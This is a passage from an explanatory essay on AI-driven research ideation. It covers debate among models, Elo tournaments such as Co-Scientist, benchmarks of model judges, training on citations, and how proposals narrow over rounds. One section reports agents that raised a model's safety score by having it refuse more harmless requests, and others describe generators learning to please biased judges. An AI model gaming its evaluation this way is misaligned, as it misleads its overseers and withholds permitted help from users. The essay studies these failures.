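| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | yes | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | no | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Discussion lowered the mixed groups' loss by about 4%, although only the first row's change was statistically significant, and Schneider and Schramm didn't correct for having run four tests. Discussion didn't help the copies, which is discouraging for a model that can consult only itself. Mixing models lowered the loss about as much as discussion did, even before any discussion took place.

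The forecasters had little new to tell one another, because the extra information some of them received didn't improve their forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes another experiment in which giving each agent different evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

Argument can also persuade a judge of something false. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave judges both an answer and the reasoning behind it. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers when the reasoning was fluent. Strong judges used the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but arguments that looked high-quality misled them too. In a debate about research plans, where nobody can look up the answer, the more fluent side would have the same advantage.

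### Training on deliberated judgments

Mule and colleagues also tried to distil slow judgment into a small model. They asked GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, to compare 2,125 pairs of research ideas and explain its choices step by step. They kept the 1,369 explanations that led to the right answer and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The small model's score rose from 25.3% to 25.5%. Fine-tuning on just 170 explanations taken from the papers themselves raised it to 37.5%.

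Training on actual outcomes worked much better. The same small model reached 77.1% when it learned only which idea had won, without any reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions reached 72.7% without example explanations and 68.9% when it started from GPT-5's explanations. The explanations did keep the model writing coherent reasons, whereas without them it learned to give only the answer.

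The experiment had a single round, and the teacher was a much larger model rather than the student given more time to think. GPT-5's explanations may rely on knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks, so the student could copy the form of an argument without being able to judge whether it was true. The experiment also used far fewer explanations than outcomes, 1,369 pairs against more than 10,000. A fairer test of Christiano's proposal would train a model on its own deliberated answers, without using real outcomes to decide which to keep, and check its first answers against real outcomes after every round.

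## Can a tournament among sampled proposals find the better idea?

A tournament is a form of best-of-n for judges that compare two candidates at a time. After the judge has compared many pairs of proposals, the model revises the leaders and enters them again. Google's Co-Scientist, a research system that works this way, steadily produces hypotheses that its judge prefers to its earlier ones. But in tests against human experts, language-model judges have matched the experts' choices only about 40% to 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect the judge's preferences rather than better hypotheses.

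### How the ratings work

Tournaments of ideas usually keep score with the same Elo ratings as Go and chess programs. If proposals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating becomes

R_A + K·(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if the judge picked A and 0 if it picked B. K sets how far one match can move a rating, and B loses as many points as A gains.

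Suppose the team with one GPU has a leading plan rated 1,300, and its model writes a new plan that enters at 1,200. The new plan's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.25) = 0.36. With K = 32 (an assumed value), a win raises its rating by 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points, and the ratings become 1,220.5 and 1,279.5. A loss lowers its rating by only 11.5 points, because it was expected to lose.

Comparing every pair among 100 proposals takes 4,950 matches. A tournament that uses ratings needs far fewer because it can stop giving matches to proposals that keep losing. Repeated matches also average out some of the judge's random errors but, like repeated votes, they don't remove a consistent preference.

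### Google's Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 models with different instructions. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and the copies then repeat five kinds of work:

1. **Generate.** One copy searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
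2. **Review.** Another looks for errors in each hypothesis and searches the web to see whether it is already known.
3. **Compare.** Every hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1,200. The judge settles matches between leading hypotheses with a simulated debate of several turns, and gives the others a single short comparison. Similar hypotheses are more likely to meet, and new or highly rated ones get priority.
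4. **Revise.** Another copy combines, simplifies or extends the leaders. Each revision is a new entry and the original stays in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis.
5. **Summarise.** Another copy collects the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other copies' instructions.

The last step lets the system improve during a run without any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Co-Scientist is therefore another amplifier without distillation.

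### Do higher ratings mean better hypotheses?

For 203 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues divided each run's hypotheses into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. The ratings of the leading hypotheses rose over the run and had not begun to level off by the end. But these ratings only compare hypotheses with one another, and Gemini decided the matches, so the ratings would also have risen if the revisions had only become more appealing to Gemini.

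*Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) has the same difficulty, because its system measures progress by having a language model compare new hypotheses with the abstract of a published paper. Human judges may be stricter. In a small tournament in *AInstein* (2025), the paper's authors compared anonymised solutions from language models with real abstracts, and the real abstracts won 17 of their 18 matches.

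To check the ratings against known answers, Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. So the tournament can pick out correct answers to questions that reasoning can settle, but reasoning usually can't settle whether a new hypothesis about a disease is correct.

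In another test, closer to research, the system had to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 recent biology papers without seeing the papers. The review scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with an automated measure of the ideas' quality, which rose to 0.23 when the reviewing copy also had the summary of recurring criticisms. In the best-of-n model, a correlation of 0.23 makes the best of eight ideas about 0.32 standard deviations better than average. These correlations are for the review scores, so the tournament's verdicts may be better or worse.

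The reviewing copy gave the ideas in these same papers, which were already published, an average of 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without web search and 2.38 with it. A judge without search would therefore reward old ideas as if they were new.

Experts also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary language models on 11 biomedical goals, without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). But if all four systems were equally good, each would be expected to average 2.5, and with only 11 rankings, chance would typically shift that average by about 0.34. Gottweis and colleagues say the study is too small for reliable conclusions.

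Laboratory tests are better evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, and experts chose three to test. One of them, KIRA6, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, a very low concentration. It took 180 nanomolar to do the same to a non-leukaemia control line, and 870 and 1,750 nanomolar for two other leukaemia lines. The other two drugs had little effect.

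Experts picked these drugs from the top of the rankings, and the team didn't also test low-ranked suggestions, so the tests can't show whether the tournament helped. The best single result for the ranking comes from microbiology, where the top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published, about how some genetic elements spread between species of bacteria.

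### How often do judges agree with experts?

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament with human judges. Each of 24 systems received the titles and abstracts of the works that a real paper cites, and proposed a new method. Then 105 computer science researchers made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between the proposals.

Extra work on a proposal sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. One agent system built on DeepSeek V3.2 used almost seven times as much text as the model alone and rated 177 points higher, which means that experts would prefer its proposal about 73% of the time. Another system used even more text and rated 189 points below the model alone.

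Fourteen language models judged the same pairs and agreed with the experts on overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. The team with one GPU and a single week most needs to judge feasibility well.

Experts who judged the same pair agreed with each other only 56.8% of the time. If their disagreements were pure noise, even a perfect judge of their shared opinion would match any one expert only about 65% of the time. The best model scored higher than that, so its score and the experts' agreement rate probably aren't directly comparable.

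### TASTE: choosing between AI safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton tried to collect expert judgments in AI safety that other experts would agree with (*TASTE*, Anthropic Fellows Program, August 2026). In this field there is often no way to measure whether a project succeeded.

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated each one, and the team filtered these and added some of its own, ending up with 45. The same model then wrote about 80 proposals per question. Several rounds of best-of-n selection, with the model as judge, helped reduce these to 135 proposals, three per question.

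Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience rated the proposals, four to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

At first, the researchers barely agreed. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

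| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

The last row is based on only 18 pairs. Discussion raised agreement only when the researchers ended up strongly confident, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

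For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least 2 points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

The 77% human agreement is an estimate, because the two proposals in a pair often come from different questions that different people rated. For each proposal, the team randomly drew a score from a researcher in the other discussion pair, then checked whether the higher-scoring proposal matched the label. This was possible for 85 of the 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

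The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41% and were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's score is only narrowly above chance. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and it was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats the team tried.

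A tournament compares proposals that answer the same question, and the models did worst on such pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about four of the remaining 18, which shared a question. The models focused too much on how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason for concern about systems like Co-Scientist, whose judge always sees the research goal.

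TASTE could also underrate the judges. Claude had already discarded most of the drafts, leaving proposals that a language model found hard to fault. Judges that share Claude's opinions would have trouble telling these proposals apart, even if they could easily reject the discarded drafts. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not.

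### SoundnessBench: spotting a flawed plan

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether models can tell if a planned experiment would properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026, kept those whose reviewers were confident and gave similar soundness scores, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, and another checked the extracted claims against the paper. The benchmark has 1,099 proposals, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

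Twelve models labelled every proposal twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. These are the averages:

| | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Chance of placing a sound proposal above an unsound one | 58.9% | 58.2% |

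The last row follows from the other two if a pair with the same verdict counts as a coin toss. The strict instructions made the models reject far more proposals but didn't make them better at telling which to reject. GPT-5.4 had the best result with ordinary instructions, 69.6% on the same measure, but rejected all 1,099 proposals with strict instructions.

The conference reviewers had seen full papers, including the results, so their scores may reflect how the experiments turned out. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of those that the researchers called unsound. But the models could recognise gross errors. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when the team replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis.

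A judge's general tendency to approve proposals does no harm in a tournament, because the result depends only on which proposals the judge prefers. But a tournament produces a winner even when every proposal is unsound, so a system that spends computing time on the winner also needs a judge that can reject it.

### From accuracy to gain

The best-of-n formula converts these accuracies into expected gains, measured in standard deviations of quality among the proposals:

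| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain from best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models on SoundnessBench | 58.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Fable 5 on TASTE | 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Best model in Ideation Arena | 72.6% | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Researchers on TASTE (estimated) | 77% | 0.75 | 1.07 |

By these figures, researchers choosing among eight proposals would gain more than twice as much as Fable 5 would. But the formula assumes random pairs, while TASTE keeps only pairs with a clear difference and SoundnessBench leaves out middling proposals. Both people and models would probably be less accurate on random pairs.

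The bigger assumption is that the experts' preferences match research value. In the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues found that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only an experiment can settle these disagreements. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead two researchers to agree on a wrong prediction.

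Experts may prefer the proposals that look most complete. In Ideation Arena, ratings for overall quality followed ratings for specificity very closely. Winning proposals tended to contain formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while losing ones were often short and vague. Detail makes a plan easier to carry out, but it doesn't make the central idea true.

Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues address this gap. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, language-processing researchers wrote ideas and blind-reviewed them alongside ideas from language models. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* compared the results when people carried out human and model ideas. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, the models' ideas could be novel but were weaker on feasibility, and the gap between an idea's early promise and its results could widen after implementation. A judge that rewards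 novelty could therefore favour the ideas that disappoint most in practice.

Checking a judge against real outcomes takes many finished experiments. A developer needs roughly 150 pairs of them to have an 80% chance of telling a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

### What would a model learn from the winners?

A developer could train the model on a tournament's results by teaching it to prefer the winner of each match to the loser, as EvoTune did with programs. Co-Scientist doesn't do this. Gottweis and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a future improvement, but with feedback from people and experiments, which would bring in information from outside the tournament.

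If the judge were right 60% of the time and training recovered half the gap between the winner and the average, each round with eight proposals would improve the average proposal by about 0.22 standard deviations. The same formula applies to any other trait the judge tends to pick. In matches between systems of similar strength, the judges in Ideation Arena picked the longer proposal up to 62% of the time, depending on what they were judging. At 62%, the winner of eight would be 0.52 standard deviations longer than average, and training would lengthen the average proposal by about 0.26. Proposals would get longer slightly faster than they got better. Some of the extra length would be useful detail, since the human experts also picked the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time.

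A preference for whichever proposal comes first or second is less of a problem than a preference for length or style. On TASTE, swapping the order changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, but this bias doesn't depend on what a proposal says, so judging each pair in both orders removes most of it. Co-Scientist's simulated debates also greatly reduced the advantage of being the second proposal. A preference for length or style affects which proposals win, and a model trained on the winners would learn it.

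A judge might also favor its own writing, which is a concern when Gemini both writes and judges the hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues had four other language models rank Co-Scientist against three ordinary models, and all four preferred Co-Scientist. Two of the judges were OpenAI models, and one of the competitors was OpenAI's o1, so Gemini's preference for its own writing can't be the whole explanation. But judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so all four might favor the same kind of polished proposal.

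A model trained on human preferences would also learn some shortcuts. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' choices, accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. The models' written reasons often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model trained to satisfy the same researchers could learn to propose those techniques whether or not they suited the problem.

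## Can hindsight serve as the stronger teacher?

The judges in these tournaments had to guess which proposals would turn out well. For ideas from a few years ago, the results are known because other researchers have tried them. A developer can train a model to prefer the ideas that succeeded, giving it only the information available beforehand. Waiting for results then replaces tree search as the slow procedure. Models trained this way can predict how a field will receive a paper, sometimes better than experts or much larger models. But their developers haven't yet tested whether the ideas these models favour lead to better research.

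### What a model can learn from old results

Suppose the team with one GPU has records of 100 earlier attempts to filter training text, and 20 of them raised the score. Even if nothing in the descriptions shows which filters worked, a model trained on the records can learn to give a new filter a 20% chance of success. That is below the team's guess of 30%, and low enough to make the longer run the better choice.

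The records have to include the failures. If researchers published all 20 successes but only five of the 80 failures, a model trained on the published papers would learn that filters work 80% of the time.

### 720,000 pairs of papers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over all future years:

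I(p) = Σ E[c_t(p)]

Here c_t(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t. In practice, they use the citations a paper has received so far.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to the end of 2024. Both papers in a pair come from the same narrow subject area and about the same time. The more cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total, so papers with 100 and 75 citations don't qualify. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs.

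A language model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of the two papers, reasons about them and names the paper it expects to have more citations. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows Qwen3-30B's accuracy before and after this training. An answer counts as correct only if the model is right with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

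| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, September to December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Citations, biology papers from another website | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

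On the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, so the trained model roughly matched a much larger one. The result for late 2025 is especially useful because Qwen3-30B came out that July and could not have memorised those papers. Most of these tests use pairs with large gaps (at least 32 citations in the first), so accuracy on random pairs would be lower.

The model's training carried over only partly to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a version on computer science papers alone, its accuracy on physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points when the training included physics. The gain in biology amounts to only nine more pairs judged correctly.

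Tong and colleagues also tested pairs linked to the same computer science professor and pairs on very similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so author, institution and broad topic can't explain the whole gain.

### Training an idea generator on the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge, which has learned from outcomes, to train a second model to propose ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes titles and abstracts for eight possible follow-ups. The judge compares all 28 pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the ideas that win more often.

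Three other language models compared the trained generator's ideas with the untrained version's for 200 papers, and the majority preferred the trained generator's idea 81.5% of the time. On papers published after the training period, they preferred it 83.0% of the time. But when the generator was trained with rewards from a judge that had never trained on citations, it still won 73.0% of the time on the first set and 70.5% on the later papers, so most of the apparent improvement didn't depend on hindsight.

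The three models predicted which idea would collect more citations. On pairs of real papers, their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time. However, the abstract of a real paper usually reports findings, while the abstract of an untested idea can include any claim, supported or not. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact. The generator may have learned to propose better research, or only to write abstracts that resemble those of highly cited papers.

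### What citations miss

Citations arrive slowly, and some influential papers get few at first. Tong and colleagues counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when they were 7 to 19 months old, so that test measures early attention, although their definition of impact covers all future years.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) add in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections. Reviewers also can't see future citations when they decide whether an idea deserves attention.

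Citations may also reflect popularity. Tong and colleagues treat the judge's success at predicting online attention as a sign that its judgment generalises, but we would expect the same success from a judge that had mostly learned which papers people notice.

Even a perfect predictor of citations is only as good a judge of research as citations are. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with citations, and citations have a correlation of 0.4 with an idea's true value. If the judge's errors are unrelated to value, its scores have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with value. In the best-of-n model, that judge picks the better of two random ideas 60% of the time. Predicting citations perfectly would raise this to only 63%. The 0.8 and 0.4 are invented, and the second would be very hard to measure.

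### A teacher that knows what happened next

From a citation count, a model can learn which paper did better, but not why. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that also has the later evidence. This evidence is "privileged" because it is available during training but not when the model is in use.

Their main experiments concern quantum research. They turn each paper back into a proposal, with its problem, method, evaluation plan, expected contributions and risks, and leave out everything that came later. A language model called the student then learns to judge these proposals in repeated rounds:

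1. The student scores a proposal, or picks the better of two, using only the proposal and the literature of the time.
2. Another component compares its answers with reference answers and collects the mistakes.
3. The teacher, also a language model, receives the mistakes and the later evidence, such as results, follow-up papers and citations. It then revises the student's written scoring guide, rules and notes. For example, if the student rated a proposal as very novel because of unsupported claims, the teacher can require stronger evidence for that rating.
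4. A screening step rejects revisions that give away outcomes. The rest must pass a test on proposals held out from training.

The student's weights never change, so the lessons are in text, as in the notes that Liu and colleagues used for program search.

To test whether the later evidence mattered, Fan and colleagues ran the same procedure with a teacher that didn't receive it. With GPT-5.4 mini, the student picked the better proposal in 56.7% of pairs without revisions, 53.3% with revisions from the uninformed teacher and 66.7% with revisions from the informed one. These percentages are consistent with a test of 30 pairs, which would make the informed teacher's advantage over the uninformed one four pairs. The reference answers also came from a panel of language models that had read the later evidence, so they don't directly measure success.

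Fan and colleagues also predicted the personal preferences of seven quantum researchers, who each made 15 choices for training and 10 for testing. The full system scored 69.3% on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, and it scored 67.0% without the hindsight-trained parts. If all 70 test choices had counted equally, that difference would amount to less than two choices.

Hindsight can also be trained into the model's weights. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from about 14,000 published papers. For each one, a language model identified the five to seven earlier works that shaped it, explained how they led to the new idea and listed criteria that a similar idea should meet. In one version of the training, a model writes an idea using this analysis, then learns to write the same text from the earlier works alone. This resembles expert iteration, because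 a better-informed copy of the model teaches the ordinary one.

Another version uses reinforcement learning to reward ideas that meet the criteria, and it gave the largest gains in finding new directions. The reconstructions seem fairly accurate, since 16 of the 20 authors who replied were satisfied with them. But the criteria come from the paper that somebody wrote, so a better idea based on the same literature could score lower.

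### Learning from choices instead of outcomes

Gong and colleagues trained models on journal decisions in eight social sciences. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, and a fixed procedure reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing. The models learned to predict the tier from the pitch, using 2,094 to 5,593 examples per field. On articles published after June 2025, the accuracy of each field's best model ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

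In management, a model with only 4 billion parameters was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members and an average of 31.1% for 11 frontier models. The comparison disadvantages the editors, because each pitch received only about three of their ratings and they agreed very little. A model trained on thousands of decisions averages out much of that noise. But an article's real reviewers had also seen its methods and results, so Gong and colleagues don't treat its tier as its true quality.

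*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains idea generators on individual raters' opinions. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas that no one had tried. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the rater's scores, froze it, and used it to train a small idea generator. Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote the idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording wouldn't raise its score.

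The two PhD researchers preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 36 of 60 comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The two researchers seem to have similar tastes, since the reward model trained on the second researcher's ratings ordered the first researcher's pairs correctly 74.7% of the time, almost as often as the one trained on the first researcher's own ratings (76.6%). Models trained on the language models' ratings did so only 54% to 67% of the time. Gu and colleagues' method can therefore produce ideas that fit a researcher's taste, at least to some extent, but it cannot determine whether that taste is good.

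### The Go network that learned from people

AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play, beat a network trained on human games from an online Go server. It never predicted professional moves as well as that network did, but it became the stronger player after about 20 hours of training, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

The evidence on which network better predicted the winners of professional games is less clear. Silver and colleagues write in their manuscript that the human-trained network was better at this too, but according to *Neural Networks for Chess*, their graph shows that the self-taught network overtook it after about 15 hours.

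*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) gives one reason why a good predictor of moves can be a weak player. Its own moves, or its opponent's, lead to positions that rarely occur in professional games, so it has few examples to imitate. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained has a similar problem. It was trained on papers written by people, then used to score ideas that a model wrote to get high scores from it.

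AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known.

### Does imitation have a ceiling?

Silver and colleagues argue that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it. A model that perfectly copies a community's judgments also copies its mistakes. It can still beat most individual members, as the management model did, by averaging out their random errors. But it can't correct errors that most of them share, such as dismissing the kind of work that Szegedy says people at first called useless.

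Outcomes contain information the research community didn't have when it chose. Suppose 100 research groups face the same decision. Eighty choose approach A, which succeeds 25% of the time, and 20 choose approach B, which succeeds 40% of the time. A model that copies the groups' choices in the same proportions succeeds 28% of the time, while a model trained on their results would always recommend B and succeed 40% of the time.

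This is one round of policy improvement. The groups' results are estimates of Q^π, where π is the community's policy, and the model picks the action with the highest estimate. There are no estimates for approaches that no group tried. The estimates can also be misleading, because if the groups that chose B had better equipment, the others might not succeed 40% of the time by switching.

How far the reply applies depends on what the training labels record:

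| Training labels | What produces them | Do they include later results? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in TIGER | a rater's opinion of an untested idea | no |
| Journal tiers (Gong and colleagues) | reviewers' and editors' opinion of a finished study | partly |
| Reference answers (Fan and colleagues) | language models' opinion after reading later evidence | partly |
| Citations (Tong and colleagues) | later researchers' choices about what to cite | partly |
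| Leaderboard results (Mule and colleagues) | measured performance | yes |

Training on human data need not limit a system to human-level performance if it also uses search. AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and hand-designed features, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. It then lost to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11, so the human contribution may have held it back somewhat.

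### Has anyone run a second round?

None of these systems repeats the loop with new outcomes from its own proposals. Tong and colleagues trained their idea generator against a fixed judge, and Gu and colleagues trained theirs against fixed reward models. Gong and colleagues trained on a fixed set of journal decisions, and *IdeaAnchor* uses papers published between 2023 and 2025. Fan and colleagues' procedure runs in rounds, but every round uses evidence about past papers.

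Fan and colleagues come closest in a live trial, where 20 researchers explored proposals while the system updated its estimate of each person's taste. When its ranking differed from a simpler system's, the researchers engaged more with its choice in 68.4% of non-tied cases. This is new feedback, but it records which proposals people inspected, refined or adopted, not which ones worked.

A developer could retrain a citation judge every year on the latest papers. That would keep it up to date, but the new results would mostly come from other people's ideas. For the model to learn from its own proposals, research teams would have to carry them out and wait for the results. If each round needed 18 months of citations, five rounds would take seven and a half years. Widespread use could also distort citation counts, because researchers who followed the model's advice would cite one another, and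 the topics it recommended would collect citations whether or not they were the best ones to study.

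## Why do proposals grow alike when search results are trained back in?

Each round of training on search results makes the model's proposals more alike, which leaves less to gain from selecting the best ones. Game programs limit this exploration collapse by making the search try moves to which the network assigns low probability. Language models have no equally dependable safeguard, and their research ideas are less varied than people's even without this kind of training.

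### How one round narrows the next

In the invented Go position with four moves, the network gave move D a probability of 5%, and the search used 12 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for D was therefore 0.75%. Suppose the network learns this target exactly and the program searches the position again. D now gets about one simulation, so its next target is 1/1,600, or 0.06%, and in the third search it gets none.

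This is the right outcome if D is a bad move. But if D wins through a line that takes 50 simulations to find, the loop has dropped a winning move even though every step worked as intended. The search concentrates on moves to which the policy gives high probability, training raises the probability of the moves the search kept, and the next search starts from those raised probabilities.

A rare research idea can disappear faster than a common one. An idea that a model proposes 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of appearing among eight proposals. When it doesn't appear, the evaluator can't pick it, and training on the winning proposal usually makes the idea rarer.

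### Five rounds of best-of-8

Suppose the quality of a model's proposals follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the model samples eight proposals for each of many problems, a perfect evaluator picks the best of each eight, and training fits a new normal distribution to the winners. The winners are on average 1.42 better than the proposals they came from. They also vary less, with a standard deviation of only 0.61, so the second round starts with that smaller spread, and both its gain in quality and the spread of its winners shrink in proportion.

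| Round | Spread at the start | Gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 3.35 |

If the spread had stayed at 1, five rounds would have gained 7.1. Because the spread shrinks each round, the total gain can't pass 1.424/(1 − 0.611), or about 3.7. Larger samples raise this limit only a little. Best-of-100 gains 2.51 in the first round but cuts the spread to 0.43, so its total can't pass about 4.4.

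The original model would produce a proposal 3.7 standard deviations above its average about once in 8,000 attempts. In this calculation, the loop makes the original model's rarest successes routine but never produces anything better. Real training can do better, because a network may generalise from one problem to another and a search may build on earlier winners to reach something that no single sample would contain, both of which happened with AlphaGo Zero.

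### An evaluator with a lasting preference

An imperfect evaluator can make mistakes of two kinds. Some are random, like the noise in a small test set that changes every time. Others come from a lasting preference for some trait of the proposal, such as polished writing. Suppose polish has nothing to do with quality, and compare two evaluators:

- Random errors: score = 0.5 × quality + 0.87 × fresh noise
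- Lasting preference: score = 0.5 × quality + 0.87 × polish

Both scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality at the start. These are the total gains from repeated best-of-8, in starting standard deviations:

| Rounds | Quality, random errors | Quality, lasting preference | Polish, lasting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
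| 5 | 2.76 | 1.67 | 2.90 |

The two evaluators give indistinguishable results in the first round. They diverge later because a model can learn to write polished proposals but can't learn to make noise favor them. When the evaluator has the lasting preference, quality gains at most 1.8, while polish gains up to 3.2.

The proposals still vary in quality at the end, with a standard deviation of 0.87, but the evaluator can no longer detect the differences. It gives a better idea with less polish the same score as a worse idea with more. Further rounds add nothing, though picking the best of the next 8 proposals with a perfect evaluator could still raise quality by 1.23. A developer whose loop has stopped improving might therefore gain more by changing the evaluator than by sampling more proposals.

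Chen and colleagues, who ran the August 2026 safety study, found a lasting preference of this kind in an additional experiment. Twelve agents spent a week training an open 32-billion-parameter model to behave better in simulated conversations. A model that refuses more requests looks safer in such conversations, so the team separately measured refusals of harmless requests and rejected versions that clearly refused more of them than the original model did. The agents submitted 340 versions, and 73 failed a check, 69 of them because of refusals. The highest-scoring version closed 48% of the safety gap by the study's measure, but the best version that passed every check closed only 22%. The refusal check worked here because the team had guessed in advance that versions might score well by refusing more.

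### How game programs keep unlikely moves in play

In Hex, the term that brings the search back to neglected moves also makes it try every untried move. The term divides by a move's visit count, so an untried move has an infinite score. There are at most 81 empty cells, so trying each move once takes less than 1% of the 10,000 simulations.

Silver and colleagues protected unlikely moves in AlphaGo Zero by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities for the position at the root of the search, which is the one the program is about to play from:

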